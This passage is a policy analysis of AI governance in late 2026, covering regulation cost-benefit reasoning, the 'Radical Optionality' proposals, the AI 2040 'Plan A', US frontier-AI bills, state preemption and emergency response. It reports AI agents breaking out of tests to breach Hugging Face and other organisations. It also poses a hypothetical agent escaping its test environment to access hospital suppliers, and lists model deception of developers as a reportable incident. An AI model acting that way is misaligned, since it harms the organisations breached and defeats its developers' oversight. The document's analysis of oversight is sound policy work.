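Suppose the harm would cost $10 trillion, unnecessary rules would cost $100 billion, and q is 25%. The right-hand side is then $75 billion. If the rules would prevent all of the harm, restricting now is worthwhile when p exceeds 0.75%. If they would prevent only a tenth of it, p must exceed 7.5%. If they would also cost ten times as much, because nobody manages to repeal them, p must exceed 75%. These figures are invented, but they show how two people who agree about the danger can disagree about regulation.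 The formula doesn't help with human extinction, because if H has no limit, any p above zero justifies almost any rule.

### What radical optionality asks for

Winter and Bullock start from four assumptions:

1. Transformative AI could really arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what its benefits and risks will be, or how best to manage them.
3. A technology that matters this much to national security will inevitably need some government oversight.
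4. Building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

In a preview version of the essay, Winter and Bullock listed a fifth, that the benefits will probably outweigh the risks. Leaving it out makes the argument easier for pessimists to accept.

The measures in the essay fall under eight headings:

- **Information.** Companies would publish some facts about their models and report more sensitive ones to a government agency. Auditors would later check whether companies follow their own safety plans.
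- **Whistleblowers.** Employees could report serious dangers to the government without losing their jobs, even if the company had broken no law. Releasing a model as capable as Mythos without warning would probably have been legal.
- **Sharing.** Agencies and allied governments would exchange findings securely, and competition authorities would make clear which safety information companies may share with each other.
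- **Flexible rules.** An agency would decide which models count as "frontier" and update the definition, and some rules would take effect only when a trigger occurs.
- **Testing.** Congress would give the government's civilian testers a basis in statute, more money and a wider remit, and governments would subsidise independent testers.
- **Security.** The government would write voluntary standards for protecting models from theft, and could make them a condition of grants and contracts.
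- **Hiring.** Agencies would recruit more experts than they currently need and could call on a reserve of specialists from industry in an emergency.
- **State laws.** Congress would not override state AI laws until it had decided how to handle the same problem federally.

Much of this is ordinary administrative reform, but Winter and Bullock want governments to spend an almost unlimited amount of money, effort and political capital on these measures. They argue that even if a measure has a 95% chance of being a waste of money, the other 5% would justify the cost a thousand times over.

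That is an exaggeration for any particular measure. For a $1 billion programme to be worth a thousand times its cost in expectation, the benefit in the 5% case would have to be $1 billion × 1,000 ÷ 0.05, or $20 trillion. The programme would break even with a benefit of only $20 billion in that case, which is quite plausible if it helps prevent a serious cyberattack or pandemic. But many programmes could pass that test, including some unrelated to AI, so a finance ministry can't use it to decide which to fund first.

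### Would it really cost companies so little?

Winter and Bullock say that taxpayers would bear the costs and that the burden on AI companies would be negligible. The claim about companies is most convincing for reporting duties. They estimate that Biden's proposed reporting rule would have required about five companies to send the government one email every few months. When the Commerce Department asked for comments, the affected companies did not object to the basic idea. However, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted changes to what they had to report and how often, and stressed that the government had to keep the information secure.

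Companies would need people to run the tests described in the email and lawyers to check it. If each of five companies needed ten full-time staff for this, at $400,000 a year per person, the total would be $20 million a year. That is far less than the cost of training frontier models, and the companies already do much of the testing. The burden would grow if a fixed threshold brought in smaller companies as computing became cheaper, which is a good reason to let an agency update the definition.

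The essay does not estimate the cost of mandatory testing. The testers' wages would be a small part of it. A company would lose far more by having to hold back a finished model while it waited for a result. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before releasing it, so a month-long test could have fitted into that time. A test that had a queue, or that began only when the company was ready to release the model, would have delayed the release.

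The cost also depends on what happens when a model fails. Amodei wants a qualified outside body to test the largest models for danger in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the first three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release. If each of the four tests wrongly failed 5% of safe models, and the errors were independent, then

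1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%

of safe models would fail at least one test. A company could appeal or test again, but that would take time. Amodei thinks this is worth it, as it is for aircraft.

The claim that burdens are low holds for reporting and probably for voluntary testing, but a compulsory test that can stop a release is regulation, with the drawbacks that Thierer worries about. The preview of *Radical Optionality* included mandatory government testing among its measures but did not specify whether a failed test would block release.

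### Does it suit the industry too well?

AI companies have supported many of these measures, which makes some people suspicious. In *Import AI 456*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark agreed with every recommendation in the essay (Clark, 2026). Amodei says that Anthropic and others campaigned for measures that keep options open because these felt like all that was possible, and that such measures "are not enough". A company that wanted to avoid strict rules could support disclosure and research for years while it kept releasing models.

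Bullock (2026) expects capable regulators to benefit companies as well as the public. If voters suddenly demand action, he says, companies may prefer a government that can act precisely to one that overreacts. This is reasonable, and industry support doesn't make a measure bad. A better test is whether companies still support the next step when the evidence justifies it. Anthropic's call for mandatory testing counts in the company's favour, though a large company can also afford tests that would hurt a smaller competitor.

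### Would anyone use the capacity?

A government could have excellent testers and read every report, yet never act on what it learns. A reader commenting on Bullock's article called deciding when to use the option "the harder problem". The rules with triggers in *Radical Optionality* are a partial answer. Combining them with the previous section's duty on a minister to publish a decision by a deadline would make inaction more visible, although the minister could still decide to do nothing.

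The eight headings also lack a power to cut off a deployed model, although that capability was decisive more often than any other in the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues. Winter and Bullock deliberately left out any large expansion of emergency powers because they fear that a government in control of advanced AI could use them to entrench itself or punish its opponents. Their example is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In their view, the government appeared to be abusing emergency authorities to punish a company for its position in a contract negotiation, but it might need the same authorities in a real crisis. Under their plan, officials might learn early that a model was dangerous and still have to ask Congress for the power to withdraw it.

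### Could officials abuse the new powers?

Winter and Bullock argue that reports, whistleblower protection and safety tests increase a government's ability to protect people much more than its ability to threaten them. They rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies, and they suggest that officials should be allowed to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Clark is less confident, because a determined government can often use a power more forcefully than its drafters intended. Bullock himself says he can't promise that nobody will abuse the new powers.

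Political supervision is also a weaker safeguard when politicians themselves might misuse the agency. Another reader of Bullock's article noted that in June 2026 the Supreme Court had ended the independence of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices privacy and competition, so the president can now fire its leaders at will. An agency that can redefine "frontier model" without a new law can keep up with the technology, but a president could also press it to write the definition to target a company he dislikes. Requiring the agency to publish its reasons and letting companies challenge them in court would reduce this risk but slow the agency somewhat.

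### Is there enough political will?

Winter and Bullock consider their measures more realistic than the alternatives, since California and New York have passed transparency laws while a treaty banning frontier AI has no chance in the near future. They advise people who want stricter rules to support these measures in the meantime. But realistic measures can also fail. By their count, Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023, and few people in Washington have treated proposals for a federal testing regime as serious legislation. Britain gives its AI Security Institute roughly ten times the funding of its American equivalent, and Winter and Bullock think even that is far too little.

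This weakens their claim that governments should spend almost unlimited political capital. Congress has little time, and the new majority already has an agenda for its first 100 days. A vote on whistleblowers may use up goodwill that a testing bill would need. Supporters would do better to agree on an order of priority, perhaps starting with hiring and a statute for the testers, because those take longest to produce results.

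### What happens when the public becomes alarmed?

Political will might arrive suddenly. In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht expects a volatile period between the widespread use of AGI and the development of superintelligence. AI that can do most remote office work could put many well-connected people out of work at about the same time. Countries without access to the best systems might fear falling behind for good, and some might attack before a rival grew stronger. Legislators would struggle to understand what was happening, but they would become willing to pass drastic measures they had previously refused to discuss, some of which would be disastrous.

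He thinks it is too early to write detailed policy on superintelligence, because nobody knows what the systems will be like and earlier proposals mostly did not apply. To prepare for calmer decisions, he wants people to work with unions and political parties on job losses, widen other countries' access to AI, and help governments understand the technology.

His argument depends on a gap between AGI and superintelligence, and he says most of it would not apply to a very rapid takeoff. If he is right, governments have a deadline for building capacity, because an agency that starts hiring after the first mass layoffs will be competing for experts while Congress writes laws without their advice. But capacity alone won't make the volatile period safe, since better-equipped officials could also carry out a bad law more effectively.

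### Should a government choose its goal first?

Others think a government can't build the right capacity without knowing what that capacity is for. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that officials have to know what they are aiming for before they can regulate or react. His post introduces AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), a scenario that recommends a course of action through 2040 called "Plan A".

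In the scenario, the United States realises that it cannot safely slow down alone and offers China a joint system of regulation. The two governments take control of the supply of new AI chips, trace existing ones, and move the chips into data centres that inspectors from both sides can audit. The group estimates that the system would cover about 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

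Both countries then raise a shared limit on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI systems are about as good as the best human experts, and use those systems to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the aims people intend. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the plan rests on four principles. Governments should buy time, make AI research public, and spread the technology widely so that no company or country has a monopoly. They should also keep progress reversible, which includes destroying data centres built under the deal if it collapses. The plan doesn't slow development further because treaties tend to break down, hidden chips become more dangerous over time, and better technology eventually lets people train powerful AI on modest hardware.

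The plan's supporters see only a 5–20% chance that something like it will happen. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt it, but he considers every alternative worse.

The deal may be harder to sustain politically than to verify technically. Inspections can reveal that a country has broken the deal, but they can't give it a reason to stay when its leaders or relative power change, as Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. A deal that a president signed in 2029 would have to survive the elections of 2032 and 2036. In an online discussion of AI 2040, one commenter wanted a stricter deal that also limited the publication of AI research, because a much more efficient learning method could make control of data centres useless. Kokotajlo replied that such limits would also make it harder for the public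 to judge the risks.

Plan A and Leicht's essay disagree about whether detailed planning is useful this early. Alexander cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that major change comes in a crisis and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready. That seems right about the politics, although a ready plan can be a bad one. A government can learn from Plan A without adopting it. If it might want a verified deal with China, someone has to develop the inspection methods years beforehand. *Radical Optionality* does not list this work. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the US dialogue with China to prepare verification measures now, which would keep the option open without committing either country to a pause.

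### What if the whole premise is wrong?

All these proposals treat transformative AI as a serious near-term possibility. In March 2025, Marcus saw "almost zero chance" of AGI within two to three years. He argued that language models still could not generalise reliably, reason well about abstractions or keep facts straight, and that these problems had gone unsolved for a quarter of a century. Some of his evidence is now out of date, such as the multiplication errors of a small OpenAI model, and systems like Mythos are far more capable than those he was criticising. But his forecast runs until March 2028, so it has not yet failed. He also objected that chip controls and huge investments in data centres could prove mistaken if language models are the wrong route to AGI, and this objection still applies. He wants governments to fund research on other approaches as a hedge.

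The AI Now Institute is more worried about how the promise of AGI affects politics before AGI exists. It argues that this promise has become "the argument to end all other arguments", which companies can use to justify investment and environmental damage. Warnings about extinction can have the same effect, by making flawed products look extremely powerful and encouraging a race with China. The institute cites a 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey predates the models of 2026, but the institute's argument about who benefits from the promise of AGI doesn't depend on when the survey was done.

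Timothy Lee objects that telling a government to "take AGI seriously" gives it very little to do. *Radical Optionality* answers this objection better than most writing on the subject because it lists steps that officials could start on immediately. Plan A is even more specific, but much of it depends on a president and a Chinese leader making choices that few politicians have endorsed.

Winter and Bullock concede that their measures would be mostly redundant if AI progress stalled. That is too pessimistic, because governments already have trouble with current AI. The measures hold up unevenly:

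| Measure | If AGI is decades away | If present harms should come first |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Useful to any agency that buys or oversees AI | Useful if some of them work on housing, hiring and benefits systems |
| Incident reports and whistleblower protection | Useful, since current models already cause accidents | Useful if they cover fraud and discrimination as well as catastrophes |
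| Government testing | Useful for cyberattacks, less so for loss of control | Useful if testers also examine products in everyday use |
| Protecting models from theft | Worth doing for models with military or hacking uses | Low priority |
| Power to block a release | Hard to justify beyond the clearest dangers | Useful only if it covers ordinary harms |
| Inspections agreed with China | Little immediate use | Low priority |

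The first three are the safest choices, but their details matter. A reporting duty limited to bioweapons and loss of control would not cover the housing authorities that used facial recognition on their tenants. Including such cases would cost more and involve many more companies, so the estimate of five companies and an occasional email would no longer apply.

The near-unlimited budget is much harder to defend if the critics are right. A government that expects AGI in 2060 should still hire testers, but it should weigh their salaries against other spending, such as the salaries of nurses and tax inspectors.

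## Which rules for AI companies will lawmakers have to decide on?

Congress has never passed a law on the safety of frontier models. The members who take their seats on 3 January 2027 will have several proposals to consider, but any bill that has not become law by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Some sponsors are already rewriting their bills.

Two of the bills have sponsors from both parties. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026 to make the largest developers manage catastrophic risks. On the same day, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). The other main proposals come from the Democratic side. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has published six principles. Trahan has drafted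 a liability bill, the CLAIM Act. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence.

### What the companies have already promised

For now, the main national commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to the Czech news site iDNES.cz (2026), each company must set up controls to track what its models can do, form an internal team to run those controls, work with independent outside auditors, and create an independent committee to oversee the team.

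The companies did not agree on dates for these duties until 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 they are to form their teams, hire their auditors and announce how they will stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their controls, and they "will aim to" have the board committees meet to review compliance.

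Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can fine a company for missing a deadline, and the companies choose their own auditors. The accord could still help Congress because, starting in January, committee chairs can subpoena the auditors' contracts and the board committees' minutes, and some of those records would not exist without the accord.

### Safety standards

Lawmakers first have to decide who writes the standards. Under the FRONTIER Act, each large developer would write, publish and follow its own safety framework, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements. Cantwell wants enforceable standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses the government's civilian AI testers. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, would have NIST publish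 guidelines on using AI agents safely. Common Dreams describes the guidelines as voluntary.

Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers of duties in the FRONTIER Act, with each tier adding to the one before:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
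| Large | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, and pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed outside body to judge whether the safeguards are good enough |

Because of the revenue tests, a laboratory that had spent $20 billion but sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, however powerful its model. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. If someone learned to train a dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, Congress would probably have to pass another law.

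Officials writing the minimum requirements would need to know which test results signal danger, and AI companies hold most of that knowledge. The bill gives the Under Secretary 180 days after it becomes law to issue the requirements. NIST usually takes longer. Congress asked it for a general framework on AI risk in January 2021, and it published one two years later.

### Should anyone approve a model before its release?

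Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could release a model without permission but would have to publish a report on the model's abilities and risks by the day of release. Cantwell wants independent audits before release, according to the National Law Review. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed a SAFE AI Act that would have NIST lead the testing of models.

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, would go furthest, with a licensing system modelled on the one for national banks. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Congress would license any AI company valued at $1 billion or more, while a new authority would grant charters to smaller ones. Companies would have to renew their charters every ten years. High-risk systems would need testing in isolated government facilities, then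 federal approval, before release. Her framework does not yet define "AI company", so a bank that builds its own fraud-detection model can't tell whether it would need a charter.

An approval system needs a pass mark and enough testers to avoid a queue. If five companies each released four frontier models a year, and each test occupied a team for four weeks, the tests would take 80 weeks of work a year. One team would fall behind, and two could keep up only if the releases were evenly spaced. Recruiting these teams could easily take a new authority two years. Government testers already examine some models under voluntary agreements, so Congress could get results sooner by making those tests compulsory and later adding the power to block a release.

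### Incident reports

Companies could report incidents with much less preparation, because they already do so in California. The proposals differ mainly in what counts as an incident. The FRONTIER Act would include theft of a model, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Cantwell's list adds dangerous hacking abilities, failures of critical safeguards and unsafe recursive self-improvement (AI systems building more capable AI with little human involvement), according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five companies to tell Congress about incidents within 48 hours of detecting them.

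The AI Kill Switch Act allows 15 days, but it might not have covered the incident its sponsors had in mind. Two days before they introduced it, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models, including an unreleased one, had broken into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, during an internal test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties. The FRONTIER Act fits the case better because it would require developers to report loss of control, and larger ones to also report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally.

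A company that hides an accident may be caught only if an employee speaks up. The FRONTIER Act came from a June draft that protected whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July bill dropped those protections, and ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that employees would have no way to report a violation. Obernolte introduced a separate whistleblower bill in May 2025, but no committee has voted on it.

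### Outside audits

An auditor can check that a company keeps its promises or judge whether the promises are good enough. The FRONTIER Act includes both. Auditors would check each year whether large developers had followed their own frameworks. Very large developers would also hire an "independent verification organisation" licensed by the Under Secretary. This organisation could see unredacted records at any time, and if it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

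The second job is much harder. The bill's benchmark is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings $5 billion of benefits a year and might cause a $1 trillion disaster. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected annual loss is $100 million and the model passes, but at 1 in 100 the loss is $10 billion and it fails. No auditor can currently tell those two probabilities apart, so the verdict would depend on a guess. The benchmark would also allow a more useful model to be more dangerous, even though the people at risk may not be the ones who benefit.

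Audits have unusually broad support. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said that large developers and safety advocates both back disclosure and third-party auditing (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). But developers would pay their own verifiers, who might go easy on a client to keep the contract. Under the bill, Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether the verifiers were independent. The 180-day deadline also applies to licensing. Verifiers would then have to apply, hire staff and learn each company's systems, so their first serious assessments would probably arrive in 2028.

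### Could victims sue?

Trahan published her draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October 2026, the same day Cantwell published her principles, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The draft would let victims sue a developer in federal court when its AI system causes harm by doing something that would be unlawful for a person, and state laws would still apply. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have a narrower bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking.

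A liability law would not require a new agency, and companies might become more careful as soon as it passed, but the first judgments would take years. Breaking into a computer is a crime if a person does it knowingly, and courts would face the difficult question of what "knowingly" means when software does it. Congress could avoid that question by defining the forbidden conduct without reference to anyone's state of mind.

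Lawsuits are also a weak deterrent against the largest disasters, because a company can lose no more than it is worth. If a company worth $10 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is only 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million. It would have little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Compulsory insurance would help up to the limit of the policy.

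### Who could order a shutdown?

Federal officials have already had to improvise. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). LawAI, the institute where Winter and Bullock work, criticised the federal response in its commentary on the June draft as heavy-handed and lacking due process for the affected company. It wants Congress to pass a proper statute instead.

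| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
| What it covers | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including internal use | Systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million the year before |
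| What allows an order | An imminent catastrophic risk | Loss of control, or unintended conduct causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage |
| Largest penalty for defying it | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million a day |

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* gives the conditions for an order under Lieu's bill. The bill would require companies to build a way to shut a system down, with rules due 90 days after enactment. Without one, a company could not carry out an order. Obernolte and Trahan would let the government act before any harm occurs, but they define the catastrophe narrowly, as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

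The FRONTIER Act also includes more protection against abuse. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, so the government would need a new finding after 135 days at most. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive a copy of every order.

The two bills conflict. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through that act. If Congress passed both bills as written, a company ordered to shut down by Homeland Security could argue that only Commerce had the power. Lawmakers should settle which department has it before an emergency, since a dispute over jurisdiction could use up the hours in which a shutdown would still help. They also have to decide whether to trust a politically appointed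 secretary with the power, and whether that official will have staff who can interpret the test results.

### Would a federal law override the states?

States have gone ahead without Congress. The lawyer Jonathan Tam, in *United States*, a survey of frontier AI laws, compares their main duties:

| State | Main duties | Starts |
|---|---|---|
| California | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents | January 2026 |
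| New York | The RAISE Act sets safety and reporting duties similar to California's | January 2027 |
| Illinois | Annual independent audits of compliance | 2028 |

California generally allows 15 days for an incident report, while New York allows 72 hours. A company could meet both by using the shorter deadline. Industry groups worry more about conflicting definitions and duties. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports CCIA's estimate that federal preemption would save the government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA forecasts from faster use of AI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on that forecast.

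After the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, Trump tried to curb those laws without Congress. In December he signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. States with "onerous" AI laws also lost access to part of a federal broadband fund. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. The privacy group EPIC argues that the president has no power to do more than this.

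The pressure has still worked in some states. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits xAI and the Justice Department had filed against the original, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Utah's frontier AI bill passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the bill, later beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

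Obernolte and Trahan first proposed a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI models. Fiefia told a Washington panel on 1 December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The FRONTIER Act as introduced is narrower. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but states could still protect children and regulate the businesses that use AI. Trahan's office says the clause targets the California, New York and Illinois laws, though the word "new" makes it open to dispute whether the clause covers duties already in force.

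On 19 November Trahan proposed a federal floor instead, which would override only weaker state laws. Deciding which laws are weaker is easy for deadlines but can be harder for audits. A state might require an audit every two years, published in full, while the federal law required one every year, published with redactions. Unless Congress names an official to compare the laws, the courts will do it case by case. Lieu also wants a floor and is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure.

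### A pause, or a ban on superintelligence

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports Sanders' argument that if the heads of AI companies admit they are losing control of their technology, it is irresponsible to let them make it more advanced. He and Casar would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had its rules in place. They would also direct the government to seek agreements with other countries. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reports that Sanders has proposed 20 years in prison for anyone who develops superintelligence. After the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause, a superintelligence ban and regulation of the industry, and Casar publicly agreed. Ansari has no committee leadership post that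 would let her schedule a vote.

The effect of a ban on superintelligence would depend on how lawmakers define the term. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sen. Bernie Sanders' summary of the bill, includes AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Most researchers would call that AGI, and some would say that current models already qualify. A second test covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A permanent ban based on the second test alone would leave today's products legal, but officials would struggle to prove that a model had this ability before the model used it.

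Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans a narrower bill that would ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist. Inspectors would need to see what the companies do with their models internally, and no agency can currently demand that access.

A pause could start the day it became law, but nobody knows how long it would last. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the agency opened a year later and the Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013. Under the Sanders and Casar plan, senators who wanted to prolong the pause could delay the regulator, while a president who wanted to end it could quickly staff the agency with people who favoured light rules. Congress could prevent both by writing an end date and minimum safety requirements into the law.

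### Counting the votes

Democrats can pass any of these bills through the House if they stay together. With all members voting, the numbers are:

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 of 435 | 260 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 of 100 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 of 435 | 260 | 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 56 | 11 |

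A bill could pass the House even if 42 Democrats voted no. In the Senate, for every Democrat who votes against ending debate, one more Republican has to vote for it. The House figures assume that the Minnesota recount stands and that Republicans win both Louisiana runoffs. Each runoff that Democrats won would reduce the 30 by one.

A recent vote on building permits shows how hard it would be to override a veto. On 19 November the Senate passed a bipartisan bill to speed up construction projects, including data centres, by 62 to 33, after voting 70 to 27 to end debate, according to Holland & Knight's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Package; House Action Is Next* (2026). Trump supported the bill and both parties had negotiated it for months, but it still passed with two votes fewer than the 64 needed for a two-thirds majority of the 95 senators who voted.

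### A strong law early in 2027, or gridlock until 2028?

Supporters of a strong law have some reason for hope. The FRONTIER Act has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, Hawley and a few other Republicans want tougher rules for developers, and 66% of registered voters in an October survey wanted more regulation of AI. The National Law Review suggests that the Republicans' poor midterm result could make the party and the administration reconsider their resistance. Trump has also changed course before, asking for voluntary versions of tests he had stopped requiring.

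Gridlock seems more likely, at least on a comprehensive law. The administration has opposed binding safety rules, and Democrats disagree among themselves about licensing, liability and taxes. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take over part of their work. By late 2027 both parties will be preparing for a presidential election. The National Law Review expects hearings first and thinks many of the proposals may not become law before the 2028 campaign.

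Preemption makes agreement harder. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act offered companies and their Republican allies one set of national rules in exchange for audits and reporting duties. A federal floor, which lets states set stricter rules, removes most of that benefit. It satisfies Democrats who want to keep the state laws, but gives four Republican senators much less reason to support the bill. Alan Butler of EPIC told the panel on 1 December that Congress should match the strongest state protections. If it did, companies could get nearly uniform rules while states kept their existing safeguards. The two sides might settle on that, though states would still want the freedom to respond to new dangers.

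A narrower law on incident reports and audits has a better chance of passing, particularly if its sponsors attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress normally finishes that bill in December, so the new members could first pass such a law at the end of 2027, and the rules would follow in mid-2028. Lieu is trying to get the Kill Switch Act passed before the old Congress ends on 3 January, less than a month away. A major AI accident could speed up any of these bills, but members would then be voting on shutdown powers they had not had time to compare.

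If Congress passes nothing, large developers will still have to follow the state laws. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, two days before the new Congress meets.

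## Could a government handle an AI emergency today?

None of those bills is likely to help in an emergency this winter. Officials would have to rely on the laws, staff and contacts they already have, and two events in 2026 give some idea of how they would do. On 18 June, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until 10 September, 84 days later. In July, about three weeks after the Medicare incident, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

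Judging by these cases, a government could probably cope with an incident that a company notices quickly and wants to stop. It would do much worse if the company noticed late, kept quiet or refused to cooperate.

Suppose that one Friday night an American company's AI agent, without being told to, leaves its test environment and starts logging in to the computers of hospital suppliers in the United States and Europe. Over the next hours and days, people in the company and in several governments have to make decisions, and delaying the early ones leaves fewer options for the later ones.

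### Who notices, and how soon?

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). It told the public the next day. METR, which investigated separately, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

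Other cases took longer to be disclosed. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* describes a series of such disclosures by AI companies, often made weeks or months after the event. Some companies came forward only after independent researchers had found the breakout.

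The delay before a government hears about an incident has three parts:

total delay = time to detect + time to identify the source + time to report

For Hugging Face, the first two parts took nine days from the start of the attack and the third took one, so a 48-hour reporting deadline would have made no difference. Of the 84 days in the Medicare portal case, the same deadline would have saved 82 if the agent's developer knew on the first day, and none if it found out on 9 September. Most of the reporting proposals in Congress deal with the third part, which is the easiest to put in a law.

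Governments could help with the first two by comparing reports from victims. A hospital supplier may ignore one strange login, but an official who hears of the same login at 40 suppliers would not. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI security threats. The plan also recommended better frameworks for responding to incidents, according to SC Media's *Trump's AI Action Plan pairs security push with regulatory rollback*. Such a centre would be less useful against an agent that left few traces, because victims would have little to report.

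### Does the company have to tell anyone?

The company in the example now knows what happened, but no federal AI law requires it to tell the government. A 2022 law provides for operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, but that duty falls on the victims. California's 15-day reporting deadline applies to developers, but a loss of control must be reported only if it causes death or injury, so a break-in that hurt nobody might not need to be reported.

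Australian law has a similar gap. Operators of critical infrastructure must report a serious cyber incident within 12 hours of becoming aware of it, and a lesser one within 72 hours. An operator that doesn't know about an intrusion can't report it, and these deadlines don't apply to a foreign developer that does know.

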